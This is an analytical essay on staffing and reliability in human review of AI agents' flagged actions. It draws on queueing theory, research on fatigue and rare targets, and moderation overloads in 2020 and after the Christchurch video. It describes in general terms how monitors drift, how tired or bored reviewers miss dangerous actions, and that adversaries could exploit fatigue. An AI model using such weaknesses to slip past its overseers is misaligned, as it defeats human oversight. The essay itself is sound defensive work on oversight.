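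Engineers have studied this most closely in computer systems. They call the extreme case a metastable failure, which *Formal Analysis of Metastable Failures in Software Systems* (2025) defines as a temporary failure whose effect persists after its cause has gone. *Metastable failures in distributed systems* (Bronson and colleagues, 2021) proposed a general framework for such failures. Huang and colleagues then searched public incident reports and studied 22 metastable failures at 11 organizations. In more than half, retries kept the system down. Programs that got no response in time repeated their requests, which kept the servers too busy to respond.

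*Analyzing Metastable Failures* (Isaacs, Alvaro and colleagues, 2025) uses a simulation to show how this can prevent recovery even when there is a lot of slack. The simulated server can handle ten requests a second and normally gets five. During a ten-minute surge, it gets 15. Each client times out after five seconds and may retry up to five times. The server recovers if its queue has room for 35 requests, but with room for 150 it doesn't recover in the half hour after the surge.

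The queue length matters because clients give up after five seconds. A request at the back of a full 150-place queue waits about 15 seconds, so the client has already sent another by the time the server reaches it. With 35 places, the wait is at most about 3.5 seconds, and the answers arrive in time. A review team can have a similar problem if it works through its oldest flags after the agents have moved on, while newer flags wait until it is too late to act on them as well.

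Amazon Web Services (AWS), the cloud computing company, had a failure of this kind in October 2025. According to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption*, a software fault cut off access to a database, and a system that manages AWS's physical servers lost contact with many of them. Engineers restored the database at 2:25 a.m. The management system then tried to reconnect to so many servers at once that its attempts expired before they finished, and it put them back in the queue. It made no progress until engineers began limiting incoming work and restarting machines at 4:14 a.m. to empty the queues. The delayed work then overloaded another system, and AWS's virtual servers fully recovered only at 1:50 p.m., more than 11 hours after engineers restored the database.

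Huang and colleagues prove that a system always recovers from an overload, once the cause has gone, if its normal load is below its capacity divided by the maximum amplification. The maximum amplification is the largest factor by which an overload can multiply work or shrink capacity. In the simulation, five retries can turn one request into six, so the server would be guaranteed to recover only if its normal load were below 1.7 requests a second.

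Under this condition, ten reviewers are safe if a backlog can add less than 25% to their work, and twelve are safe if it can add less than 50%. Suppose that whenever the wait exceeds an hour, people and agents produce three repeat flags for every ten original ones, and each repeat takes a full review. After the eight-hour surge, the ten reviewers get 52 flags an hour instead of 40. They can review only 50, so the backlog keeps growing. The twelve reviewers still recover, but they need about 15 hours instead of eight, even without counting repeats during the surge.

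Capacity can also shrink under load. *Characterizing Metastable Faults and Failures* (2026) distinguishes failures in which feedback adds work from those in which it reduces the system's ability to do the work. A long surge could reduce a review team's capacity if reviewers become tired and slow, or call in sick.

Extra reviewers are an expensive way to protect against such loops, and Charapko (2024) argues in *It Is OK to Be Metastable* that keeping a system out of the vulnerable range is sometimes impossible. It usually makes more sense to weaken the loop. Brooker (2021) quotes Bronson and colleagues' view that the feedback loop is the root cause, since many different triggers can set it off. An oversight pipeline could merge repeat reports into one flag and limit how often a blocked agent can retry. If repeats in the example took one minute each instead of 12, they would add only 2.5%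 to the load, and all three teams would recover.

Feedback loops run over hours in review teams, more slowly than in servers, so managers have time to notice and intervene. I know of no measurements of how many repeat flags a backlog produces in AI oversight, so a company would have to estimate this from its own records.

### When the monitor gets worse

A company with a less reliable monitor needs more human review, but the extra flags may overwhelm its reviewers. In *Operating Imperfect AI*, Wang and Rachev (2026) calculate how a company should respond.

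In their model, software gives each task a risk score and then either decides the task itself or sends it to a team of reviewers. The software's reliability switches at random between better and worse states. They call a change for the worse drift. During drift, a task with a given score has a higher expected cost if no person looks at it. The company should send a task to a reviewer if

*c*(*x*, θ) ≥ *h* + Δ*V*(*q*, θ)

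Here *c* is the expected cost of leaving a task with score *x* to the software in reliability state θ, and *h* is the direct cost of a review. Δ*V* is the future cost of adding a task to a queue of *q* tasks, which arises because later tasks may have to wait longer.

The best flagging threshold therefore depends on both the backlog and the monitor's reliability. As the queue grows, Δ*V* rises, and the company should send only riskier tasks to people. Drift makes unreviewed tasks more dangerous, which is a reason to lower the threshold. But it also means that more urgent tasks are probably on the way, which is a reason to save reviewers' time for them. Wang and Rachev prove that the threshold should fall during drift if the first effect is always at least as large as the second.

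They also find that no threshold policy works beyond a certain load. Some tasks are too risky to leave to the software, and there are more of them during drift. If, on average over the long run, these tasks arrive faster than the team can review them, either the queue grows without end or the company breaks its own safety standard. Suppose that in the example 40 flags an hour need a person in normal times and 80 during drift. Ten reviewers can keep the queue stable only if drift takes up less than 25% of the time, and twelve only if it takes up less than 50%.

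This limit is too loose for planning because it doesn't account for how long each period of drift lasts. Suppose the monitor is unreliable for one week in every five, or 20% of the time. Ten reviewers are then within the limit. But by the end of the bad week they have a backlog of 5,040 flags, a new flag waits more than four days, and clearing the backlog takes three weeks. The queue is mathematically stable, but for most of the five weeks review comes too late to stop anything urgent.

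Wang and Rachev's simulation avoids this problem by making drift very short. The software is also unreliable 20% of the time, but each unreliable period lasts only five minutes on average, although retraining a model takes hours to weeks according to the paper. Reviews in the simulation take 50 seconds, so five minutes of drift there is equivalent to 72 minutes with 12-minute reviews. Ten reviewers would then fall behind by only 36 flags. The queue can absorb such a short drift, but the simulation provides little evidence about a monitor that takes a week to repair. It also contains an arithmetic error, since five reviewers who each handle 1.2 tasks a minute have a capacity of 6, not the stated 7.5.

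In the simulation, a fixed threshold produced an average loss of 58.4 units, compared with 27.0 for one that responded only to the backlog and 26.1 for one that responded to both backlog and drift. Nearly all of the reduction therefore came from responding to the backlog. But also responding to drift cut the share of severe errors from 4.7% to 2.5%. This suggests that a company that cares mostly about rare, serious harm should track its monitor's reliability, even if doing so barely changes the average loss.

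The advice to lower the threshold during drift is less well supported. Wang and Rachev's proof requires the added danger to outweigh the added value of reviewers' time at every risk score, including zero. In their simulation, drift adds no danger at a score of zero, so the condition fails if drift makes reviewers' time more valuable. The threshold still falls in the simulation, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

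In Bartolucci and Vivo's example, the threshold moves the other way. When risky cases become more common, reviewers' time becomes so scarce that they check only cases with at least a 33% chance of error, compared with 11% before. The results differ partly because Wang and Rachev model a given score becoming more dangerous, while Bartolucci and Vivo model high scores becoming more frequent without any change in what a given score means. A capability jump that confuses the monitor is closer to the first case, and an attack that the monitor recognizes well is closer to the second. So before a company moves the threshold, it should find out whether its monitor has changed or its traffic has.

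Wang and Rachev also assume that the company knows at once when drift begins, that reviewers never make mistakes, and that drift always ends on its own. The first assumption is doubtful just after a release, when nobody knows how the monitor performs on the new model. *Oversight Has a Capacity* models reviewers whose reliability falls as their load rises. In that case, a large number of extra flags would be less useful than Wang and Rachev's results imply.

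The third assumption matters most for a lasting rise. After a capability jump, the monitor improves only if someone updates it, which often requires examples that people have judged. *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation* (Lykouris and Weng, 2024) models software that learns from human reviews, which arrive late when the review queue is congested. A backlog can therefore delay the update that would end it. To prevent this, a company could set aside a few reviewers to judge a sample of new cases for retraining, though the main queue would grow faster in the meantime.

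## How load changes the quality of review

The calculations so far assume that each reviewer handles five flags an hour with equal care, however long the queue is. Real reviewers may speed up when they see a backlog, tire after several hard days, or stop paying attention if they almost never find anything. In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, Emre Turan reports knowing of no measurements of how people tire when they review AI agents' actions. The best evidence comes from other jobs, especially in hospitals, which keep good records of both workload and results.

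### What hospital staff do under pressure

Kc and Terwiesch (2009), in *The Impact of Work Load on Service Time and Patient Safety*, studied patient transport and heart and chest surgery at a large US teaching hospital. Their data covered 17,000 trips moving patients between departments, and 2,740 patients whom the surgery unit treated between 2003 and 2006. For each trip or patient, they measured the load at the time and "overwork", meaning how far the load had exceeded its usual level over the previous four hours for transport, or the previous week for surgery.

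Both groups worked faster under load. When load was 20% higher, a trip took about 3% less time. When the surgery unit was 10% fuller, patients left about 20% sooner, a difference of more than two days. But both groups slowed down after a stretch of overwork. In the surgery unit, each extra percentage point of load that lasted a week lengthened the average stay by 2%, or about six hours. By these estimates, if load rises by 10% and stays there for a week, the slowdown cancels nearly all of the initial speed-up.

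Overwork was also associated with more deaths. When load had been ten percentage points above normal for the past week, a new patient's risk of dying in the hospital was about 9%, compared with an average of 6.8%. The estimate is imprecise, and because it comes from one hospital's records, something else about those weeks may explain part of the increase. The load at the time had no statistically significant effect on in-hospital deaths.

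If review teams respond similarly, a few busy hours may do little harm, but a long recovery could do a lot. In the eight-hour surge described earlier, nine reviewers work at full capacity for 64 hours until the backlog is gone, compared with 16 hours for twelve reviewers. Slack therefore shortens both the queue and the period in which tired people make decisions.

*Past the Point of Speeding Up* (Berry Jaeker and Tucker, 2017) used two years of records from 203 California hospitals and found a limit to how far staff can compensate for rising load. As a hospital filled up, patients at first stayed longer. Past a certain occupancy, staff shortened stays by discharging patients early to relieve the congestion. Above 93% occupancy, stays lengthened again, apparently because the remaining patients needed more work. The paper estimated that bringing in flexible staff at high occupancy could have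 saved these hospitals up to $138 million over 23 months.

If reviewers clear the easy flags first during a surge, the number of waiting flags falls quickly at first, but the remaining flags are harder on average. A manager who extrapolates from the first few hours could then underestimate how long the backlog will take to clear.

Hospital paperwork may be more like reading an agent's logs than moving or treating patients is. Powell, Savin and Savva (2012), in *Physician Workload and Hospital Reimbursement*, found that busier doctors in the trauma department of a city hospital recorded fewer patients as high-severity, which reduced the hospital's income per patient. The patients were presumably no healthier on busy days. A busy reviewer could similarly record a serious case as a minor one, making the queue look better than it is. Checking less can be a sensible response to congestion, as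 in Bartolucci and Vivo's model, but the company should decide in advance which checks to drop.

### A simulation of tiring reviewers

*Oversight Has a Capacity* calculates what fatigue could do to the review of AI agents. Turan labeled 125 actions by coding agents: 42 as safe, 52 as needing approval and 31 as ones to block. The last two groups count as dangerous. An AI model and some fixed rules gave each action a risk score, and actions at or above a threshold went to a simulated reviewer. The chance that this reviewer catches a dangerous action is

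*r*(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − *K*))

where ℓ is the number of reviews so far. *K* is the reviewer's capacity, which here means the number of reviews a person can do before tiring. If *K* is 50, the reviewer makes no mistakes in the first 50 reviews, catches 80% of dangerous actions by the 60th, and catches only 20% from the 90th onward. Turan then varied the threshold to find the share of actions to send that let the fewest dangerous ones through.

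| Reviews before tiring (*K*) | Best share of actions to send | Dangerous actions let through at that share | Dangerous actions let through if the reviewer gets everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

Adding reviewer capacity helps about as much as choosing a better threshold for sending actions to review. When a reviewer who tires after 25 reviews gets every action, 57% of the dangerous ones get through. The best threshold cuts that to 42%, while doubling the reviewer's capacity to 50 and still sending everything cuts it to 39%. Doing both, which means sending 72% of actions to review, cuts it to 22%.

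These percentages aren't estimates for a real team. Turan assumed the fatigue curve rather than fitting it to data, so the finding that more review can make a system less safe follows from that assumption. The labels are one author's judgments, and three AI-simulated reviewers with different attitudes to risk agreed only moderately about the same actions. The simulated reviewer never rests, and two thirds of the actions are dangerous, whereas 99 of 100 flags in the earlier example were false alarms.

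In this model, an extra review does harm only if it comes before a dangerous action, because it leaves the reviewer less attention for that action. If the reviewer took the most dangerous actions first, sending more actions for review could never let more danger through. A team can only sort flags that have already arrived, so ranking them by risk score should help most when the backlog is long. How much it helps depends on how good the scores are.

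The same curve illustrates why absorbing a surge by working faster is risky. Suppose the ten reviewers in the running example work eight-hour shifts, each tires after 25 reviews, and dangerous flags arrive evenly through the shift. On an ordinary day, each reviewer does 32 reviews and misses about 2% of the dangerous flags. If the load doubles and they rush through all 640 flags, each does 64 reviews and misses about 24%. With sixteen reviewers sharing that load, each would do 40 and miss 6%. An adversary could also exploit reviewers' fatigue.

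### Reviewers who rarely see a real case

People who have little to do, or who almost never see a true case, also miss things, so these results don't show that everyone's load should be as low as possible. This is the strongest objection to paying for idle reviewers.

Some of the evidence comes from vigilance research, in which people watch for a brief, rare signal and tend to miss it. Watching an agent's activity live is a similar task. Reading flags is more like medical screening, where, as *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* points out, the image stays on display until the expert chooses to move on.

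People doing that kind of work also miss more targets when targets are rare. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes a 2005 study by Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner that used an artificial baggage-screening task. People missed 7% of the targets when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. Real cases are equally rare among the flags in the earlier example.

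Any particular kind of harm is rarer than harm overall. *The ultra-rare-item effect*, by Mitroff and Biggs, analyzed millions of searches in a baggage-screening game. Players found 92% of the illegal items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. If 1% of flags are real and the real ones divide equally among ten kinds of harm, each kind makes up 0.1% of the flags reviewers read.

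*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people demanded more evidence before reporting one, but their ability to tell targets from other items did not measurably change. This shift was large, at 1.8 standard deviations, though smaller studies tended to report bigger effects, so the true figure may be lower. Professionals and novices did not differ significantly.

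Searching a picture for a few seconds differs from reading a log for 12 minutes, so the percentages may not carry over. But a reviewer who has just closed 99 harmless flags also has good reason to expect the next one to be harmless.

Slack itself has a limited effect on this problem. The experiments vary the share of cases that are real, and hiring more reviewers doesn't change that share, though each reviewer will see real cases less often. In the example with one damaging action every 17 hours, each of four reviewers would see one about every eight shifts, while each of six would see one about every twelve. If the company uses its spare capacity to lower the flagging threshold, real cases will become an even smaller share of the flags, because most of the additional flags will be false alarms.

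### Why checking reliable AI is costly to motivate

Reviewers also need a reason to look carefully. Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon of the Wharton School argue that motivating them costs more as AI improves, which they call the human-AI contracting paradox. If the AI is almost always right, careful checking almost never changes the result, so people gain little from it. Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* explains that a company might then rationally accept occasional failures, or even prefer a less reliable AI that keeps people engaged.

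Yin, Su and Li (2026), in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, prove a general version of this. In a simple case, the AI's answer is wrong with probability *p*. A worker who makes effort *e*, between 0 and 1, finds an error with probability *e*, and the effort costs the worker *e*²/2. If the company pays *R* for each correct final answer, effort raises the worker's expected pay by *R* × *p* × *e*. The worker does best by choosing *e* = *Rp*, so the company has to offer

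*R* = *e*/*p*

A worker must be paid 5 per correct answer to put in an effort of one half if the AI errs once in ten answers, and 500 if it errs once in a thousand. Checking a random sample of the worker's answers doesn't solve this, because nearly all of those are right too. Yin and colleagues show that under any rule that rewards only accuracy, the required pay grows without limit as the AI's errors become rarer.

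In an oversight pipeline, *p* corresponds to the share of flags that mark real problems, since a reviewer who marks everything harmless is wrong only about those flags. In the earlier example, such a reviewer would be right 99% of the time. Careful review therefore becomes harder to motivate when the agent behaves better, and easier when the monitor raises fewer false alarms.

The theory assumes that workers care only about money and effort, so it probably fits contractors paid per case better than safety researchers who want to find dangerous behavior. Still, *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) also found experimentally that people made less effort when they saw a confident AI prediction. In *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025), people without suitable incentives tended to accept AI recommendations even where their own judgment would have done better. Bonuses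 that targeted the cases where human judgment added most improved the joint results, but people completed fewer tasks. A company that successfully encourages careful review should therefore expect each flag to take longer, and will need more reviewers for the same load.

### Work for the spare hours

Between surges, spare reviewers can do work that is easy to interrupt, such as re-checking old cases or reading samples from below the flagging threshold. Re-checking can reveal serious cases that someone closed too quickly, and it can usually wait a week without harm.

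It also gives reviewers practice, especially if they decide before they see the AI's verdict. *The Institutional Window* (2026) models workers who learn from the AI failures they deal with, and lose skill through the cases they leave to the AI. To keep their skill constant, they have to work on at least this share of cases themselves:

*h* = γ/(φ*p* + γ)

Here *p* is the AI's failure rate, φ is the speed of learning and γ is the speed of forgetting. If φ and γ are equal, the share is 91% when the AI fails in one case in ten, and 99% when it fails in one in a hundred. Hardly any company would pay people to redo 99% of what its AI does. The result also depends on the assumption that people learn less from checking a correct answer than from dealing with a failure. But it is plausible that as AI gets more reliable, ordinary work provides less practice and the company has to arrange more of it.

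This only partly answers the objection. Old cases are mostly harmless too, so reviewers who re-check a random selection of them will still expect to find nothing. To change that expectation, the company has to mix in cases it knows are real problems.

### Finding a team's safe load

Airports already plant test cases this way. A system called Threat Image Projection adds a fake weapon or explosive to the X-ray image of a traveler's bag, and notifies screeners that it was a test as soon as they spot it. In the United States, screeners whose monthly results fall below a standard must take more training.

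Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, tested whether planted targets help people find real ones. In one experiment, 32 students found 68% of the real targets without planted ones and 76% with them, and false alarms did not increase significantly. In another experiment with two kinds of target, participants who got planted targets of only one kind became better at finding that kind but not the other.

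Other results are less encouraging. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes an earlier study in which bursts of frequent targets helped people find rare ones but also caused more false alarms. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that planted cases did not improve detection beyond the level achieved by two readers per image. So planting probably helps somewhat, for the kinds of case the company thinks to plant.

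Planting cases can also restore the worker's incentive to look carefully. Suppose the company in the simple payment example plants 5% of cases and pays a bonus of 10 for each one the worker catches. The worker's effort is again one half, however rare the AI's own errors are, and the bonuses cost 0.25 per case on average.

Planted cases are most useful for measuring the quality of review, because the company knows the right answer. It can insert them at random times, record which ones reviewers catch, and plot the catch rate against volume. Real flags may be harder on busy days, but randomly timed planted cases are equally hard on average on busy and quiet days. Since Kc and Terwiesch found that current load and accumulated overwork have different effects, the team should record both the number of flags in the current hour and how much work each reviewer has done that day and week.

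A team needs about 200 planted cases at each level of load to distinguish a catch rate of 90% from one of 80% with reasonable confidence. A team that gets 40 flags an hour and plants two more would collect 200 in 100 hours. If at least 48 flags arrive in about one hour in eight, collecting 200 planted cases from those busier hours would take nearly five weeks of round-the-clock operation. Surge drills can supply the loads that ordinary weeks never reach. A team that reads 50 cases a week and plants five more would need 40 weeks to measure one level of load, so it could detect only a large drop.

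The planted cases also have to look real. Yin and colleagues suggest reusing past AI mistakes that people corrected, which look natural but are few. Planting improves detection only for similar cases, so the catch rate will probably overstate how well reviewers would spot a new kind of harm. The company should therefore keep varying what it plants. It should tell reviewers which planted cases they missed, but not confirm every verdict of harmless, because Caruso and colleagues found that feedback after every case made people even more reluctant to report rare targets.

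The company then chooses the lowest catch rate it will accept, and the team's real capacity is the load at which the plot falls below that rate. Suppose each of the ten reviewers can close five flags an hour, but the catch rate falls below the minimum when they close more than four. The team's real capacity is 40 flags an hour, not 50. Since 40 flags arrive in an average hour, the team has no slack.

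## What happened when content moderation was overloaded

Social media companies have run review pipelines for longer than AI companies, and on a far larger scale. Software and users flag posts that may break a platform's rules, and content moderators decide which ones to remove. Enough figures are public to compare two overloads with the arithmetic. Starting in March 2020, the pandemic kept moderators out of their offices for months. In March 2019, people uploaded so many copies of a terrorist's video within a day that YouTube stopped waiting for its moderators to decide which videos to remove.

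### Reviewers go home in March 2020

Facebook, YouTube and Twitter sent moderators home that month, according to Michigan Public's *Facebook, YouTube Warn Of More Mistakes As Machines Replace Moderators*. The moderators could not do some of their work from home for privacy and security reasons. The load rose at the same time, and Facebook reported a surge in the use of its apps. The National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), which runs the US hotline for child sexual abuse material, saw 106% more suspected cases that March than a year earlier, according to Silicon Republic.

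Facebook's quarterly reports cover its main platform and Instagram. They show how many pieces of content the company acted on, for example by removing them.

| Content acted on in 2020 | Jan–Mar | Apr–Jun | Jul–Sep | Oct–Dec |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suicide and self-injury, Instagram | 1.3 million | 275,000 | 1.3 million | 3.4 million |
| Suicide and self-injury, Facebook | 1.7 million | 911,000 | 1.3 million | 2.5 million |
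| Child nudity and exploitation, Instagram | 1.0 million | 479,000 | 1.0 million | – |
| Child nudity and exploitation, Facebook | 8.6 million | 9.5 million | 12.4 million | – |
| Hate speech, Facebook | 9.6 million | 22.5 million | 22.1 million | 26.9 million |

In the second quarter, Instagram acted on 79% less suicide and self-injury content than in the first, and on about half as much child nudity and exploitation content. In *Community Standards Enforcement Report, August 2020* (2020), Guy Rosen, Facebook's vice-president for integrity, attributed these declines to the shortage of reviewers.

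Such counts are a rough measure because they also depend on how much people post and how well the software works. Gizmodo's *Facebook Says Covid-19 Shutdowns Hurt Its Ability to Fight Suicide, Self-Injury* reports that Facebook's count for suicide content was 5 million in late 2019, so most of the fall came before the pandemic could have had much effect. In Facebook's *Community Standards Enforcement Report, Q4 2021* (2021), a press call about the last quarter of 2020, Rosen said that a software fault had lowered the child-exploitation count and that a burst of viral posts had raised the previous count. The evidence that the reviewer shortage lowered the counts is strongest for suicide content on Instagram. That count fell when the reviewers left and recovered as they returned, and Rosen (2021), in *Community Standards Enforcement Report, Fourth Quarter 2020*, attributed the rise at the end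 of the year to "increased reviewer capacity".

Prevalence, the share of views that go to rule-breaking content, is a better measure because it includes what the company missed. But Facebook stopped calculating it for violent content and adult nudity that spring so that staff could work on removals. For suicide content, Facebook's *Community Standards Enforcement Report August 2020* (2020), the data sheet for the quarter, reports only that it made up less than 0.05% of views. Facebook therefore lost much of its ability to measure what it was missing when it was probably missing more. An AI company that takes people off sampling and planted cases to help with a surge would have the same problem.

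### What Facebook protected and what it dropped

Facebook tried to prioritize the most urgent cases. In Facebook's *Press Call Transcript* (2020), Rosen described an AI system that ranked content by severity so that reviewers would quickly see live videos and posts by someone who seemed about to attempt suicide. Facebook also moved some of the worst content to full-time employees who knew how to moderate but normally trained and managed the contractors, so they effectively served as an on-call reserve.

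Facebook mostly dropped appeals. Users could still say they disagreed with a removal, but staff looked at these responses in aggregate, and formal appeals fell to almost nothing. The company did find many of its own mistakes. According to Gizmodo, in one quarter it acted on 8.7 million posts under its terrorism rules and restored 533,000 without an appeal. A user whose post was not in one of the groups staff noticed had little chance of getting it back.

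Recovery took longer than the number of reviewers would suggest. By August, most reviewers were working from home, but Rosen said they still couldn't review very graphic content with other people around. Rosen (2020) reported in *Community Standards Enforcement Report, November 2020* that Instagram's figures for suicide and child exploitation returned to their earlier levels in the third quarter. Facebook's figure for suicide content did not return to its earlier level until the fourth. Michigan Public (2020) reported that more than 200 Facebook workers wrote in an open letter that November that the attempt to rely on automation had "failed" and that the company was making moderators go back to the office. The next February, 11 months after the offices closed, the company was still trying to restore its full capacity.

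### YouTube removes too much

YouTube also had too few people to check everything its software flagged. It could remove only the videos reviewers had time to confirm, which would leave some harmful ones up, or let the software remove videos by itself, which would take down some harmless ones. YouTube's *Responsible policy enforcement during Covid-19* explains that the company let the software decide, and accepted even lower accuracy for violent extremism and child safety. Removals in those areas more than tripled.

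YouTube removed 11.4 million videos in the second quarter, up from 6.1 million in the first, according to Tubefilter (2020). Some of the increase may have come from people making more videos because they were stuck at home, an explanation YouTube gave reporters. International Business Times' *YouTube Escalates Automated Content Moderation, Bans Thousands Of Innocent Videos* reports that users appealed about 325,000 removals, twice as many as in the previous quarter. YouTube reversed about 50% of them, up from 25%, so the number of reinstated videos roughly quadrupled, to about 160,000.

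This is only 1.4% of removals, but the true number of mistakes was probably much higher, since fewer than 3% of removals led to an appeal. YouTube says that in a normal quarter, its reviewers clear millions of videos that the software has flagged. In the spring of 2020, the software removed many such videos before anyone had reviewed them.

YouTube protected users from the worst consequences of these mistakes by assigning extra staff to appeals and generally not issuing strikes, the formal penalties against a channel, unless a person had reviewed the video. Twitter promised not to suspend any account permanently based on automated systems alone. YouTube began bringing back more human reviewers in September, about six months after sending them home.

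Instagram missed harmful content, while YouTube removed too much harmless content. They differed partly by choice and partly because of what their software could do. Facebook had just expanded its automatic detection of hate speech to more languages, and its removals of hate speech more than doubled during the same shortage of reviewers. But it relied heavily on people to judge suicide and child-exploitation content, so it acted on less of that content while they were away.

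YouTube's errors were also easier to see than Instagram's, because the owner of a wrongly removed video can complain, and YouTube could estimate its accuracy from the appeals. Nobody has the same reason to report each harmful post Instagram leaves up. Some outside evidence came from Australia's online safety commissioner, Julie Inman Grant, who said her agency saw a 600% increase in illegal and harmful content on Facebook and Instagram during the pandemic, according to Axios' *Facebook's content-review black hole* (2023). The increase could reflect more posting, less removal, or both.

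### Would spare reviewers have helped in 2020?

More staff in the same offices would have helped little, because the pandemic closed the offices to everyone. If a team of ten reviewers loses 80% of its capacity, it can do the work of two, and starting with twelve reviewers raises that only to 2.4. If Instagram's capacity to review suicide content fell as much as its removals did, it would have needed almost five times its usual number of reviewers to keep up.

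Keeping every flag for later review would not have worked either. A team with 25% slack that loses 79% of its capacity for three months needs about nine more months to clear the backlog, and reviewing a suicide threat can't wait that long. At both companies, most of the excess work ended up as posts that nobody reviewed or videos that software removed, rather than as a backlog.

A reserve would have helped if the closure had not affected it. Facebook could have prepared a few small, separate rooms for safely reviewing graphic content, or trained more of its own employees in advance. It brought a small number of reviewers back to offices within months, and its full-time employees were useful because they didn't depend on the contractors' workplaces. An AI company should therefore ask what could disable both its regular reviewers and its reserve at once. For example, if both groups use the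 same tool to read agents' logs, an outage of that tool would stop all review.

### How the software lost its teachers

Losing reviewers also weakened the software that was supposed to replace them. Rosen explained that when a person rules on a post, the software uses the decision to find identical copies and to learn to recognize similar posts. If each decision lets the software remove nine more copies, then every harmful post that a missing reviewer would have caught leaves ten posts up.

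A Facebook spokesperson described this to the news site Protocol as "banking" abuse images, which means cataloguing them so the software can recognize them later. Without people to do this, the software couldn't find such content at scale. "And this compounds after a while," the spokesperson said, because the catalogue falls further behind what people are posting. Quartz reports that in February 2021 Varun Reddy, a policy manager at Facebook, said the reduction in human review had changed "how effective the AI is over time".

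These statements show that Facebook's software lost accuracy, but Facebook gave no figures for how much. The effect also varied by type of content. For hate speech, the share of removed content that the software found before any user reported it rose from 89% to 95% during the shortage.

Lykouris and Weng modeled this loop between review and retraining. Facebook responded by keeping some of its remaining reviewers on measuring and correcting the software.

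### The Christchurch video

On March 15, 2019, a gunman attacked two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, and broadcast the first attack live on Facebook. According to the company's *A Further Update on New Zealand Terrorist Attack* (Rosen, 2019), fewer than 200 people watched live, and none of them reported the video. Facebook's software didn't detect it either, because it had been trained on too few examples of such footage. The first report came 29 minutes after the broadcast began and 12 minutes after it ended.

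Facebook handled that report too slowly because it prioritized reports of recently live videos only when users selected suicide as the reason, and this user had selected another. The company removed the video within minutes of hearing from the police, when it had about 4,000 views. Spare reviewers might have shortened the ordinary queue, but a better priority rule would have taken the report out of it.

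By then, at least one viewer had made a copy. Over the first 24 hours, Facebook removed about 1.5 million copies, or 17 a second on average. Sonderby (2019) explains in *Update on New Zealand* that the company "hashed" the original, computing a digital fingerprint that software can match against new uploads. Software blocked more than 1.2 million copies before anyone could see them, but the other 300,000 or so appeared on the site before Facebook removed them.

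Those copies got through because people kept changing the video. Some edited it to evade detection, while others filmed their screens. Facebook found more than 800 visually distinct versions and began matching the soundtrack when the pictures no longer matched. The work continued long after the first day. Facebook eventually removed 4.5 million pieces of content related to the attack, according to Tech Transparency Project's *Broken Promises*.

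Facebook had enough reviewers to handle the volume. Reviewing the 300,000 copies at one minute each would have taken 5,000 hours, about 4% of what 15,000 reviewers can do in an eight-hour day. But someone had to find the copies first. Once a person had identified a new version, software could block its duplicates, and each known version had nearly 1,900 copies. At 12 minutes per version, 20 people could have examined 800 versions in one shift. A small group of specialists who could start at once would therefore have helped more than thousands of extra moderators.

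Facebook also considered two ways to catch such videos earlier. It could make the software flag more live footage, but Rosen warned that reviewers might then miss real emergencies among thousands of harmless video-game streams. It could also delay every live broadcast, which is similar to holding each one until someone reviews it. The company rejected this option because there are millions of broadcasts a day and a delay would also postpone viewers' reports.

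### YouTube suspends human review

Users uploaded copies of the video to YouTube as fast as one a second during the first hours. The Independent's *New Zealand shooting*, which reprints a Washington Post article, describes how YouTube's chief product officer, Neal Mohan, and a team of "incident commanders" worked through the night. Normally, software flags a video and a moderator decides whether to remove it. Mohan's team suspended the moderators' step, so the software's decisions were final and took effect immediately. When this wasn't enough, the team disabled the option to search for recent uploads.

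YouTube chose speed over accuracy. It knew that the software would also remove legitimate news reports, and it relied on publishers to appeal. In KETR's *YouTube's Chief Product Officer On How The Company Responded To Mosque Shootings* (2019), Mohan said that YouTube had removed tens of thousands of versions of the video. Its staff felt that the problem was increasingly under control after about 24 hours, but both emergency measures were still in place after the weekend.

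At one upload a second, 60 moderators could have kept up with the copies if each copy took one minute to review, and Google had announced plans for as many as 10,000 moderators. A reserve of ordinary size might therefore have covered the peak. But the moderators would also have had to check the news reports that the software flagged, and some of the clips were only a few seconds long or turned the people into animations. Even a short wait for review would have given each copy time to spread. Spare staff would probably have been most useful after the software's decision, restoring news videos within minutes instead of waiting for the publishers to appeal.

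Both companies could contain this surge faster than the shortage of 2020 because their staff and offices were still operating and they had people with the authority to change the rules at night. YouTube had spent more than a year preparing for crises, and its team could suspend human review within hours. In 2020, the same emergency rule of removing content first and hearing appeals later became YouTube's normal practice for months.

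### A million false alarms at a child-protection hotline

In 2025, Amazon relieved its own reviewers by sending unreviewed flags to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC). The company scanned billions of items from the public web before training its AI models on them, and automatically reported 1,098,047 suspected abuse images and videos. When people later checked the reports, they found that 99.6% were false alarms, and Amazon retracted all but 4,376. A year earlier, Amazon and its subsidiaries had made 64,195 reports in total, according to The Star's *Amazon found ‘high volume’ of child sex abuse material in AI training* (2026).

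The hotline received 21.3 million reports that year, so Amazon's false alarms made up about 5% of the load. NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report* says that Amazon's reports contained no information about offenders or victims that could have helped the police. NCMEC had to find the cases where a child was in immediate danger, and it escalated about 53,000 reports, or one in 400, as urgent. The report doesn't give waiting times, so it is unclear whether Amazon's reports delayed any of the urgent ones.

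The surge in reports confused people who used the statistics. Reports related to generative AI rose from 67,000 in 2024 to 1.5 million in 2025, and most of them came from Amazon. But the reporting form had only one checkbox for generative AI. According to a letter that Stanford CIS published, outsiders could not tell for six months what Amazon meant when it ticked that box 380,000 times. A surge of false alarms can therefore mislead people planning for the next year, even if reviewers get through it.

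Amazon would have needed more than 18,000 hours to check every report in advance at one minute each, the work of about nine people for a year. But one person could have discovered the problem in ten hours by reviewing a random sample of 300 reports at two minutes each, since only about one of them would have been real. Amazon has since improved its detection, and NCMEC saw much better reports from the company in early 2026.

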